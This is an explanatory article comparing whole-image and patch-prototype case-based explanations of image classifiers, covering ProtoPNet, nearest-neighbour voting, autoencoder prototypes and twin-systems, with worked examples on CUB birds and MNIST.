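# Whole-image and patch prototypes in case-based explanations of image classifiers

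## Explaining an image classification by showing training examples

A case-based explanation of an image classifier's decision shows training images, or pieces of them, that the new image resembles. The name comes from case-based reasoning, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines as solving a new problem with the known solutions to similar past ones. Ornithologists do this when they compare an unfamiliar bird's markings with those of species they know, and a classifier can do it by comparing a new image with its labelled training images.

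Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "clay-coloured sparrow". One way to explain the label is to show the photograph beside five whole photographs of clay-coloured sparrows from the training set. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) showed lay viewers explanations of this sort in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. Another way is to box parts of the bird and pair each with a patch from the training set. The head might be paired with the head of one particular sparrow, and the wing bars (pale stripes across the wing) with a second patch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced this format in *This Looks Like That*, along with ProtoPNet, the network that produces it.

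The five photographs imply that the model gave the new picture its label because the picture as a whole lay close to these five. The boxes add a claim about location. They imply that this region of the bird matched that patch, that the match raised the score for the species, and that the pixels inside the box were responsible. A designer could draw either display for any classifier, including one that works quite differently, so the look of the display doesn't show whether these claims are true.

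### From photograph to feature map

In both studies, the network receives the photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels. Comparing pixels directly works poorly, since two pictures of the same bird shifted by a few pixels differ almost everywhere. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern, and feeds the responses to further layers of filters. Over these layers, the grid shrinks and the list of numbers at each position grows. The result is the feature map, here a 7 × 7 grid with one vector in each of its 49 cells. The vectors have 128, 256 or 512 numbers in ProtoPNet, depending on the version, and 2,048 in ResNet-50, the standard image network that Nguyen and colleagues used.

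Each cell corresponds by position to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph, and the patch format relies on this correspondence whenever it treats a cell as "the head". But the cell also contains information from pixels outside that square, because the earlier layers have already mixed them in. All the pixels that can affect a cell make up its receptive field.

Pooling reduces the 49 cells to one value per measurement. Average pooling takes their mean, and maximum pooling keeps only the largest value. *Viraliency* (2017) generalizes both by averaging the N largest values, so N = 1 gives maximum pooling and N = 49 gives average pooling.

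The choice between average and maximum pooling affects what a network learns to respond to. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, argued that a low response anywhere on an object lowers the average, so training with average pooling encourages a network to respond to the whole object. With maximum pooling, a strong response to one distinctive part is enough. They trained the same network, GoogLeNet, both ways, and classification error was similar, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with maximum pooling. When the network also had to draw a box around the object, and was allowed five guesses, it failed on 43.0% of images with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling. This difference fits the argument, but it is too small to conclude that average pooling makes a network respond to the whole object and maximum pooling to only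 one part.

The order of pooling and comparison matters more for case-based explanations. The whole-image method of Nguyen and colleagues averages the 49 vectors into one, which discards the location of everything in the picture, and then compares that average with the vectors of the training images. ProtoPNet scores each of the 49 cells for similarity to a stored patch vector before taking the maximum of the 49 scores, so it can report which cell matched best.

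In one failure that Nguyen and colleagues illustrate, their whole-image classifier labelled a photograph of an ibex "parachute" because the ibex, like the parachutes in the training set, appeared against clouds and blue sky. Sky filled much of the picture, and averaging gives every cell equal weight. A method that compares cell by cell can give the sky no weight if its stored patches show animals, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they do.

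### Distance in latent space, and voting

The vectors that a network produces are points in its latent space, and the distance between two points is the classifier's measure of how unlike two images or patches are. If φ(x) is the vector for image x, the Euclidean distance between x and y is

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖,

the square root of the summed squared differences. ProtoPNet uses the square of this quantity and converts it into a similarity score that rises as the distance falls. Nguyen and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.

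*Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that learning the map φ and then measuring ordinary distance is mathematically the same as learning a custom distance measure for the original images. "Similar", in a case-based explanation, therefore means close according to a distance measure learned in training. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this measure matters with two runs on a set of bird photographs, which used the same training photographs and comparison rule. The classifier named the right species 54.72% of the time with vectors from a network trained on general images, and 85.46% of the time with vectors from a network trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

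The comparison rule in those runs was k-nearest-neighbour voting. The classifier computes the new photograph's vector, ranks every training image by its distance from that vector, and assigns the most common label among the k closest. Nguyen and colleagues tried k at 10, 20, 50 and 100 and chose 20, which worked best.

If 14 of the 20 neighbours are clay-coloured sparrows, the classifier labels the image "clay-coloured sparrow" with a stated confidence of 70% and shows the five nearest of the 14 as the explanation. The viewer does not see the other nine clay-coloured sparrows or the six neighbours from other classes. When the winning class has fewer than five images among the 20, the viewer sees only those. For example, a winning class with two images would be shown with two photographs and a confidence of 10%.

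### Exemplars and prototypes

The photographs in that vote are exemplars, which are training images that the classifier retrieves anew for each input. A prototype is a vector that the model learns or selects during training, then stores and compares with every input.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* gives two reasons for preferring prototypes to nearest neighbours. Finding the neighbours takes many distance computations, one for each training image unless the search uses shortcuts. The neighbours may also represent their class poorly. For example, the nearest sparrow image might be blurred, with the bird half hidden by a branch. A model with prototypes can compare each input with a much shorter list, such as ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per bird species.

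Learning vector quantization, an early method of this kind, starts with one or more prototypes per class and adjusts them using the training examples. For each example, it moves the nearest prototype slightly closer if the two belong to the same class and farther away if they don't.

A learned prototype vector may not correspond to any image, which makes it hard to show to people. An early prototype network built on an autoencoder displayed its prototypes using a decoder, which turns vectors back into images. ProtoPNet instead replaces each learned vector with the nearest vector from a real training patch of the same class, a step called projection, and shows that patch.

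Methods that use exemplars and methods that use prototypes can each compare either whole images or parts. Nearest-neighbour voting uses whole exemplars, the autoencoder network whole-image prototypes, and ProtoPNet patch prototypes. Nguyen and colleagues also built classifiers that use the fourth combination, matching patches between the input and individual exemplars.

Psychologists have a parallel dispute about how people categorize things. In prototype theories, a person judges a new item by its similarity to the average of a category, while in exemplar theories they judge it by its summed similarity to remembered members. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, fitted both kinds of model to more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs and found that prototype models could do about as well as exemplar models. The parallel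 helps explain why these explanations feel natural to designers, but it is not evidence of how any given network reaches its label. The term "prototype" is also used differently for image classifiers, where a prototype need not be an average.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

In a built-in explanation, the classifier compares the input with the examples as part of computing the label. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, can't label an image without its training images. In a post-hoc explanation, a trained classifier assigns the label by other means, and someone then searches the training set for images near the input.

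The same five training photographs can either determine a classifier's label or only illustrate it. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages its feature map into a vector of 2,048 numbers, multiplies that vector by a set of learned weights for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. No individual training image takes part in the calculation. A designer can still display the nearest training images beside the label, and they may well be the ones that a nearest-neighbour vote on the same vectors would have used. Nguyen and colleagues ran both classifiers on birds with the same underlying network and got almost the same accuracy, 85.83% for the ordinary version and 85.46% for the vote. A viewer who saw the same five sparrows under each label could not tell which classifier had used them to choose it.

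Chen and colleagues apply the distinction to patches. Other networks of the time could highlight the parts of a bird that influenced a decision, and a researcher could then find training patches that excite the same filters. Chen and colleagues object that these patches would have no role in the decision, so explanations made from them would not always be faithful to it. ProtoPNet uses its similarity scores to make the decision. In their example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matches a stored head with a score of 6.499 and the wing matches a stored wing with a score of 4.392. The network weights such scores and adds them up to get the species' total.

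Building the explanation into the classifier is a real advantage, but a limited one. Nearest-neighbour voting has a built-in explanation, yet the viewer doesn't see most of the training examples that voted. ProtoPNet computes its scores on a 7 × 7 grid, then enlarges that grid to the size of the photograph to draw the box that the viewer sees. The enlargement plays no part in the scoring. An explanation can therefore do well on one of three questions and badly on another: whether the displayed examples took part in the decision, how much of the decision they account for, and whether the marked pixels produced the score.

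### Birds and ImageNet

The bird photographs in these experiments come from CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from the photo site Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It has 11,788 images of 200 species, usually split into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. Each image comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts as marked by paid online workers, and answers to 312 yes-or-no questions about the bird's appearance.

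ImageNet is much larger and more varied than CUB. Its standard version has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, including hens, toasters and parachutes. Caltech warns on the CUB download page that some of the images also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the CUB test photographs. ProtoPNet, for example, starts from filters pretrained on ImageNet.

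Birds suit this research because some pairs of sparrow species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, so it is not obvious which features identify the species, and most viewers cannot check the label themselves. People who identify birds also tend to point at parts, as in the explanation that Chen and colleagues set out to imitate. The part positions let a researcher check whether two patches that a model treats as alike both fall on, say, a wing. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models with part prototypes. They concluded that researchers had developed these models for fine-grained image classification, the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species or car models, and had applied them only to a limited extent elsewhere.

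The same features make CUB a favourable test for patch methods. All 200 species have the same basic set of parts, which Wah and colleagues said made the dataset "uniquely suited" to research on shared part models. Most of the 312 questions concern the colour, pattern or shape of one part. When a patch method is tested on CUB, its designers therefore already know that the dataset contains the kind of difference the method looks for.

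Cropping makes the task even easier. Chen and colleagues trained their main models on images cropped to the box around the bird. On full images, three of their networks scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, between four and six points below the same architectures on crops. Cropping would presumably also help a whole-image method, by removing the sky. Whole-image comparison can still work despite the tilt, as the 85.46% for nearest-neighbour voting shows.

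Probably the most important effect of the tilt towards datasets like CUB is that it lets patch methods ignore how many parts an image contains and how they are arranged. *Interpretable Machine Learning* argues for comparing parts because one aspect of an image may resemble one past image and another aspect a different one, as when a building mixes architectural styles. But according to Elhadri and colleagues, part-prototype models do not count how often a part occurs or capture relationships between the parts they detect. This matters little on CUB, because every species has one beak and two wings in the same arrangement. ImageNet's thousand classes have no common list of parts, and many of them are recognised in large part by the arrangement of their parts or by their setting.

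## Whole-image prototypes

A network with whole-image prototypes compares the entire input with each stored example, so the arrangement of the parts and the setting can both count towards a match. The simplest example is the early autoencoder network that Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. They first tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

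### From distances to a label

The first component is an encoder, a small convolutional network. Its four layers reduce an image of a digit from 28 × 28 = 784 pixels to a 2 × 2 feature map with ten numbers in each cell. The network then concatenates the cells without pooling them into a vector z of 40 numbers, so each number still corresponds to a known corner of the image.

The prototype layer stores 15 vectors of the same length, p₁ to p₁₅. They start as random points and move during training. For each one, the layer computes the squared distance to the input:

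d_j = ‖z − p_j‖².

A weight matrix W, with one row for each of the ten digits and one column for each prototype, then combines the 15 distances into a total for each digit k:

v_k = W_k1 d_1 + W_k2 d_2 + … + W_k15 d_15.

Finally, the softmax function turns the ten totals into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. After training, the decoder is used only to turn the prototypes into pictures that people can look at, and it has no role in choosing the label.

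In the simplest version, each class has one prototype and W is fixed so that the nearest prototype determines the class. Li and colleagues instead let the network learn W, so the distance to every prototype contributes to every digit's total. A large negative weight ties a prototype to a digit, because the weights apply to distances rather than similarities. In the trained network, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the digit 0 and 4.32 for the digit 1. The prototype that looks like a 1 has a weight of 0.52 for the digit 0 and −24.16 for the digit 1.

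Suppose an input lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the first of these prototypes and 1.0 from the second (the weights are real, but these distances are invented). Counting only these two prototypes, the total is −2.05 for the digit 0 and −23.73 for the digit 1. The digit 0 scores higher mostly because the input is far from the "1" prototype, which greatly lowers the score for the digit 1. "It looks like this 0" is a fair summary of the outcome, but the model reaches it largely by ruling out other digits, using the prototypes a viewer would be least likely to see.

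One of the 15 prototypes looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weight for 2 is only −2.69, while its weights for 7 and 8 are −4.82 and −4.14. Li and colleagues treat it as shared by the three digits, and point out that it would resemble a 7 without its tail and an 8 if a stroke joined two of its ends. That seems reasonable given the weight table, but a viewer who saw only the picture would probably take the prototype as evidence of a 2.

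### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂.

E is the usual penalty for wrong labels. R is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each training image and the picture that the decoder makes from its code. The other two terms deal with the prototypes, where n is the number of training images, m the number of prototypes, and f(x_i) the encoded version of image x_i:

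R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖².

R₁ is small when every prototype lies close to at least one training image, which should make the prototypes decode to realistic images. R₂ is small when every training image lies close to at least one prototype, which spreads the prototypes out over the data. On MNIST, all three λ values were 0.05.

Li and colleagues removed these terms one at a time on a second dataset, computer-rendered cars seen from 11 angles, where the task was to name the angle. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without R₂, some prototypes were nearly alike and parts of the data were left uncovered. The evidence is a set of pictures, with no measurement of realism, but the results are unsurprising given the purpose of each term.

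With both terms in place, all the decoded cars had the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat colour as unimportant for judging the angle. The averaging may also come from R₂, which has the same form as the objective of k-means, the standard clustering method that places each cluster's centre at the mean of its members. A prototype that represents cars of many colours will tend to lie somewhere in the middle of them and decode to an average car.

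The network was almost as accurate as ordinary networks. It labelled 99.22% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network, a difference of one image. On the cars, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, also a difference of one image because the test set had only 154. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, it scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

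These datasets are easy, however. Each MNIST digit is centred on a blank background, so comparing whole images amounts to comparing digits.

### Why decoded prototypes gave way to real photographs

The decoder was the part dropped in the move to photographs. Chen and colleagues write that it "fails to produce realistic prototype images" when the training data are natural images. Three of them (Chen, Li and Rudin) had helped design the earlier network.

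The failure has at least two likely causes. The first is that a code compact enough for classification cannot hold every detail of a colour photograph, which contains 150,528 numbers at 224 × 224 pixels. When the code doesn't specify a detail, the picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possibilities, which looks blurred. The decoded clothing prototypes already had a mild form of this problem, having lost stripes, collars and texture. The second cause is that a learned prototype can lie between training images. For example, a point halfway between a bird facing left and a bird facing right may not decode to an image of a bird.

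Showing a real training image avoids both problems. The designer can project each prototype onto the nearest training image, as ProtoPNet does with patches. The prototype then needs no decoding, and the network compares the input with the displayed photograph's own vector.

The drawback of this remedy is that a photograph also shows everything the encoder discarded, whereas a decoded prototype shows roughly what the vector retains. In the car example, a real training image might be bright red, and someone shown it as the reason for a label could easily suppose that red mattered. The grey-brown average would have suggested that it didn't.

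Some researchers still use autoencoders. *ProtoGMVAE* (2026) combines prototypes with a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution over vectors rather than a single vector. The model assumes that the encoded images form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and it can give a varied class several distinct prototypes.

### Retrieving exemplars from pooled features

A designer can also retrieve exemplars without learned prototypes by using the pooled vectors of an ordinary network, as in the nearest-neighbour vote on ResNet-50 features. That vote counts the first and the twentieth neighbour equally. A common alternative, which *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes as the standard protocol for testing one family of vision networks on ImageNet, gives each neighbour a weight proportional to exp(s/0.07), where s is its cosine similarity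 to the input. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with 0.8. The nearest neighbours therefore have more influence on the decision, which helps when an explanation shows only a few of them.

Such votes can be accurate. The best nearest-neighbour classifier in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) labelled 86.61% of images correctly. Accuracy kept rising as the reference set grew to include every available training image, so using only a short list of prototypes would probably reduce it.

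In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) built the vote into a network that learns from its mistakes, an idea they took partly from Li and colleagues. Each training image has its own learned radius. The image's activation is close to 1 if the input falls well within that radius and drops towards 0 if it falls outside. The network multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results up by class and picks the class with the highest total. The number of images that vote therefore varies. An input unlike anything in the training set activates few images, whereas an ordinary vote would still count the 20 nearest neighbours, however distant.

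On CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, this network scored 68.8%, and an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers scored 68.9%. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 86.7% and 87.5%. The baseline was weak, with only two convolutional layers, so these results are little evidence of how much accuracy the design would sacrifice in a strong classifier. To save computation, the network also compared each input with a sample of only 500 training images, so it might have missed a closer image outside the sample.

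Ye and colleagues describe how a classifier can predict the right label even when the most strongly activated image belongs to another class, because many weaker matches from the right class together outweigh it. Showing a viewer only the top match would then give an explanation that contradicts the label.

### Twin-systems

All these methods use the retrieved images to assign the label. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, instead leave the original classifier unchanged and pair it with a second, case-based system that uses the same training data. The network assigns the label, and its twin finds training cases to explain it. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) reports a review that found 21 earlier pairings of this kind, and says the early work mostly lacked controlled tests with users.

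According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), most post-hoc methods search for training images with similar activations, which are the raw values of the network's features. A twin-system instead searches for training images with similar *contributions*. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, and the twin takes these weights from the network.

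A network might have two features, fur and sky, with weights for "ibex" of 2 and 0. The input has activations (3, 5). Training image A has (3, 0), the same fur but no sky, and training image B has (1, 5), the same sky but much less fur. By raw activations, B is nearer to the input, at a distance of 2 against 5 for A. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of (6, 0) for the input, (6, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B. By contributions, A is therefore nearer, at a distance of 0 against 4 for B. The sky no longer affects the distance because its weight for "ibex" is 0.

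These weights are local because they depend on the predicted class, whereas a global scheme would use the same weights for every input. Kenny and Keane compared several weighting schemes, and the one based on contributions was best at finding neighbours that matched the network's predictions. The method can also help explain errors. In one MNIST example, a network misclassified a 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieved a training image of a 1 that resembled the 6.

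Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) stress in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* that twin-systems can't lower the classifier's accuracy, because a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the classifier. As with any post-hoc explanation, the retrieved images took no part in the decision, but weighting features by their contributions to it makes the images more likely to share the features that mattered, rather than merely resemble the input.

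### Frozen foundation-model features

A foundation model is a large network trained once on a huge general dataset and reused for many tasks, often after fine-tuning, which is further training on the new task. *IDEAL* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2025) examines how well whole-image prototypes work when the network stays frozen, with no further training.

They pass every training image through the frozen network, cluster the resulting vectors, and store one prototype per cluster. A new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. The results below are for a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and updates each patch's vector using all the others.

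| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ViT, random training images as prototypes | 93.23% | 72.39% |
| Frozen ViT, k-means centres as prototypes | 95.59% | 79.12% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned ViT | 98.51% | 90.29% |

The frozen system comes within three points of the fine-tuned one on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but trails it by eleven on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Preparing the system for CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes when frozen and four and a half hours with fine-tuning. With the older network VGG-16, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 16.61 points, so the small gap depends on strong features.

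Prototypes picked at random reach 93.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (first row of the table). High accuracy therefore does not show that prototypes represent their classes well, since most of it comes from the features. After fine-tuning, random prototypes reached 98.56% and k-means centres 98.53%, so the choice made no visible difference. This also weakens the test of twin-systems, because if a fine-tuned network has already separated the classes this cleanly, almost any neighbour will agree with the network's label.

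A k-means centre is an average, so, like other learned prototypes, it has no picture to show. When Angelov and colleagues replaced each centre with the nearest real training image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.59% to 94.04%. Letting nine prototypes vote raised it to 95.34%. A designer can therefore explain a classification with one real image, or show nine and get slightly higher accuracy. Either way, the stored set is large, because the default of one prototype for every ten training images yields 5,000 prototypes from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

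The distances to the prototypes may be worth displaying along with the images. For one photograph of a ship, the three nearest prototypes were ships at distances of 28.1, 28.3 and 28.7, while the most dissimilar prototypes, a bird, a deer and a horse, were all at about 53. Three ships look like a confident match, but the pictures don't show that the nearest is still more than half as far away as the farthest prototype. Angelov and colleagues found that misclassified images tended to be farther from their nearest prototype than correctly classified ones.

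### What a pooled comparison measures

When a network averages its feature map before comparing images, it is possible to work out exactly what the comparison contains. Let a₁ to a₄₉ be the cell vectors of the input and b₁ to b₄₉ those of a training image, and let ā and b̄ be their averages. The inner product of two vectors, which multiplies their entries pairwise and adds up the results, is large when both vectors have high values for the same measurements. Since each average is a sum divided by 49,

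ā · b̄ = (1/49 Σ_i a_i) · (1/49 Σ_j b_j) = (1/2,401) Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j.

The inner product of the two pooled vectors is the mean of all 49 × 49 = 2,401 inner products between a cell of the input and a cell of the training image. Some of these pairs compare the animal's head in one image with the head in the other, but others compare a head with the sky. Cosine similarity divides this mean by the lengths of ā and b̄. That can change the ranking of the training images, but it rescales all 2,401 pairs equally, so it cannot give more weight to the pairs that show the animal.

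The ibex and parachute example, reduced to two patches per image, shows how the background can outweigh the object when whole images are compared. Suppose each patch vector has four measurements, for ibex, parachute, sky and rock. The input shows an ibex against the sky, with patches (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). One training image shows a parachute against the sky, with patches (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0). The other shows an ibex on rock, with patches (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3).

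| Patches compared | Parachute in the sky | Ibex on rock |
|---|---|---|
| Object with object | 0 | 4 |
| Object with background | 0 | 0 |
| Background with object | 0 | 0 |
| Background with background | 9 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | 2.25 | 1 |

Pooling first gives the same answer. The input averages to (1, 0, 1.5, 0) and the parachute photograph to (0, 1, 1.5, 0), and their inner product is 2.25. The three averages have equal lengths, so cosine similarity gives the same ranking, with 0.69 for the parachute photograph and 0.31 for the other ibex photograph. The parachute photograph is the nearest neighbour even though the input's ibex perfectly matches the one in the other ibex photograph and matches nothing in the parachute photograph.

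In this example, the sky contributes most of the total because its patch has larger values. It can also do so by covering more area. If sky fills 40 of the 49 cells in both photographs and the object fills the other nine, then 1,600 of the pairs compare sky with sky, 81 compare object with object, and 720 compare an object with sky. ResNet-50's final features are never negative, so no pair can subtract from the total, and a mismatched object does little to offset the matching sky.

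Whole-image similarity of this kind therefore mixes object and background, in proportions that depend on their area and the strength of their features. This isn't always a fault, since sky is decent evidence for a parachute and a viewer might well want the setting to count. But the viewer can't tell the proportions from five whole photographs.

Fine-tuning can bias them further. Angelov and colleagues tested this with five classes from CUB. They added coloured squares to the training images of three classes, such as a blue square on every crested auklet image, but left the test images unmarked. With k-means prototypes, the frozen ViT beat the fine-tuned one by 14.1% on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The fine-tuned network had apparently learned to rely on the squares. The advantage of freezing was much smaller with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so it doesn't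 solve the problem for networks in general.

Pooling also discards position, so shuffling the 49 cells of either image would not change the score. (Shuffling pieces of the photograph itself would change it, because the cells' receptive fields overlap.) The network of Li and colleagues keeps the cells in order, so its distance compares the top left of one digit only with the top left of another. This suits centred digits but would be a problem for photographs, where a bird on the left of one picture should match a bird on the right of another. Pooling makes that match possible.

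The inner product ā · b̄ can still be split by input cell. It is the mean of the 49 products a_i · b̄, which a designer could draw as a heat map of how much each cell added to the match. Nguyen and colleagues compute a similar map in one of their patch-matching classifiers, using cosine similarity instead of the inner product, to decide which patches of the input are important.

The alternative is to classify the patches before combining anything. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) do this with a frozen ViT on images from inside the digestive tract. They compare each of an image's 196 patches with prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue, and call the image abnormal if at least half of its patches are classified as abnormal. This count also ignores the patches' positions. The background can still affect the prototypes through the training labels,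 because in the classification tasks every patch of an abnormal image is labelled abnormal, including the healthy tissue around the lesion. They warn that this may shift the abnormal prototypes towards the general look of such images and away from the lesion.

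## Patch prototypes

ProtoPNet also compares patches with its prototypes before combining information from different patches. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as one cell of the feature map. The model stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, or 2,000 in all.

### From 49 cells to a class total

The network begins with the convolutional layers of a standard model such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, which output a 7 × 7 grid. Chen and colleagues add two layers that process each cell of the grid separately. The second maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. A prototype could cover a block of several cells, but in the experiments each covers just one.

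For each prototype p and each cell z, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and turns it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the cell and the prototype coincide. The network keeps only the largest of the 49 scores.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, the formula inverts to d² = 1/(eˢ − 1), which gives distances of about 0.14 and 0.55, so the Brewer's sparrow prototype is about four times as far away.

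| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0.020 | 3.93 |
| 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score is much more sensitive to distance for close matches than for poor ones. Reducing the squared distance from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6 to the score, while reducing it from 0.020 to 0.001 adds 3. A few very close matches can therefore make up most of a class's total.

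That total is a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores, and softmax turns the 200 totals into probabilities. Each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and at −0.5 for every other class. If we count only the two heads, the clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow gets 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

### Training in three stages

In the first stage, the network learns the prototypes and the convolutional layers together while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. Training minimises

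L = E + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep,

where E is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The other two terms are the cluster loss and the separation loss:

Clst = (1/n) Σ_i min_(j in the class of x_i) min_z ‖z − p_j‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σ_i min_(j in any other class) min_z ‖z − p_j‖².

The inner minimum runs over the 49 cells of training image x_i. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, lowering Clst brings the photograph's best-matching cell closer to one of the ten prototypes for that species. Sep has a minus sign, so lowering it pushes the nearest of the other 1,990 prototypes away from the photograph's cells. Clst resembles the term R₂ in the network of Li and colleagues, but it compares patches and considers only prototypes of the correct class. Chen and colleagues introduced Sep.

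The separation loss (Sep) and the negative weights both discourage prototypes that several species share, so training favours parts that distinguish a species. If a clay-coloured sparrow prototype showed a plain beak, it would also match photographs of other sparrows, which would raise both the separation loss and the penalty for wrong labels.

The second stage is projection:

p_j ← the z that minimises ‖z − p_j‖, over all cells of all training images of the class.

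Every prototype is now the vector of one cell in one real photograph.

The third stage trains only the final weights. It adjusts them to reduce labelling errors, with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. Most of the penalized weights shrink to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues use the penalty to avoid explanations in which a bird belongs to one species because it does not look like another. The autoencoder network reached its labels largely in that way. Shrinking these weights makes the positive matches a more accurate summary of the decision. The three stages can be repeated.

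### How much projection can change a prediction

Projection replaces vectors that the network has learned, so it could change the labels the network predicts. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds this effect for images the network classified correctly before projection. The theorem assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, and that the final weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 between a prototype and any other class. It also assumes that the image cell nearest to each prototype stays the same after projection.

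The remaining conditions use a number δ between 0 and 1. Projection may move each prototype of the correct class by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the nearest cell of the image, and that distance may not exceed √(1 − δ). Projection may move each prototype of the other classes by at most θ times its distance from the nearest cell, minus √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ). At δ = 0.5, the limit is about 22% of the distance for the correct class and about 18% of the distance, minus √ε, for the others.

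Under these conditions, the correct class's total can fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and any other class's total can rise by at most the same amount. The label is therefore safe if the top two totals differ by at least 2Δ.

This guarantee is weak because, with ten prototypes per class, it covers only predictions in which the top class is at least about a million times as probable as the runner-up. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) equals 2 + δ(1 − δ), which is always greater than 2 and peaks at 2.25. Δ is therefore at least 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9, and the theorem covers only predictions whose top two totals differ by about 14 or more. Softmax converts a gap of 20 ln 2 into a probability ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million.

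Gaps of this size are possible. If ten pairs of prototypes each differed by as much as the two sparrow heads, the gap would be 25. But the theorem is least likely to cover photographs that could plausibly show either of two species, whose labels projection could most easily change. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the first round of training, because the weights between classes are still −0.5 when projection takes place.

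The bound is also pessimistic, since it stays above 6.9 even when the prototypes barely move. An image outside the guarantee may still keep its label. The measured accuracy of the finished networks, whose prototypes have all been projected, is better evidence that projection does little harm.

### Drawing the box

ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and finds the 95th percentile of the values in the enlarged grid. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above that value. It uses the same rule to draw the box on the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

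The box contains at least five per cent of the photograph, which is about 2,500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, while the square that corresponds to one cell has only 1,024. The box is larger still if the high values form an irregular shape or occur in two separate places. Because the percentile is calculated within one map, a prototype that matches nothing well still gets a box, and its low score is the only sign of the weak match. The rule also doesn't establish that the pixels inside the box produced the score.

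### Ten prototypes for one part

Neither Clst nor Sep requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from each other. Clst is low if each image has one cell close to one of them. Chen and colleagues show that the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay are all wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads. They present this as a sign that the latent space groups similar parts together. It also means a viewer who sees three matches for the cardinal may be seeing the same evidence three times.

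Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this redundancy in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They drew a fixed-size box around the best match for each prototype of the correct class, computed the average overlap between pairs of boxes, and subtracted it from 1. The result, called distinctiveness, is 100% when the boxes never overlap. They also retrained ProtoPNet with five prototypes per class on top of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The retrained ProtoPNet's distinctiveness on CUB was 11.99%. Its consistency, which measures whether a prototype marks the same body part in different photographs, was 1.30%.

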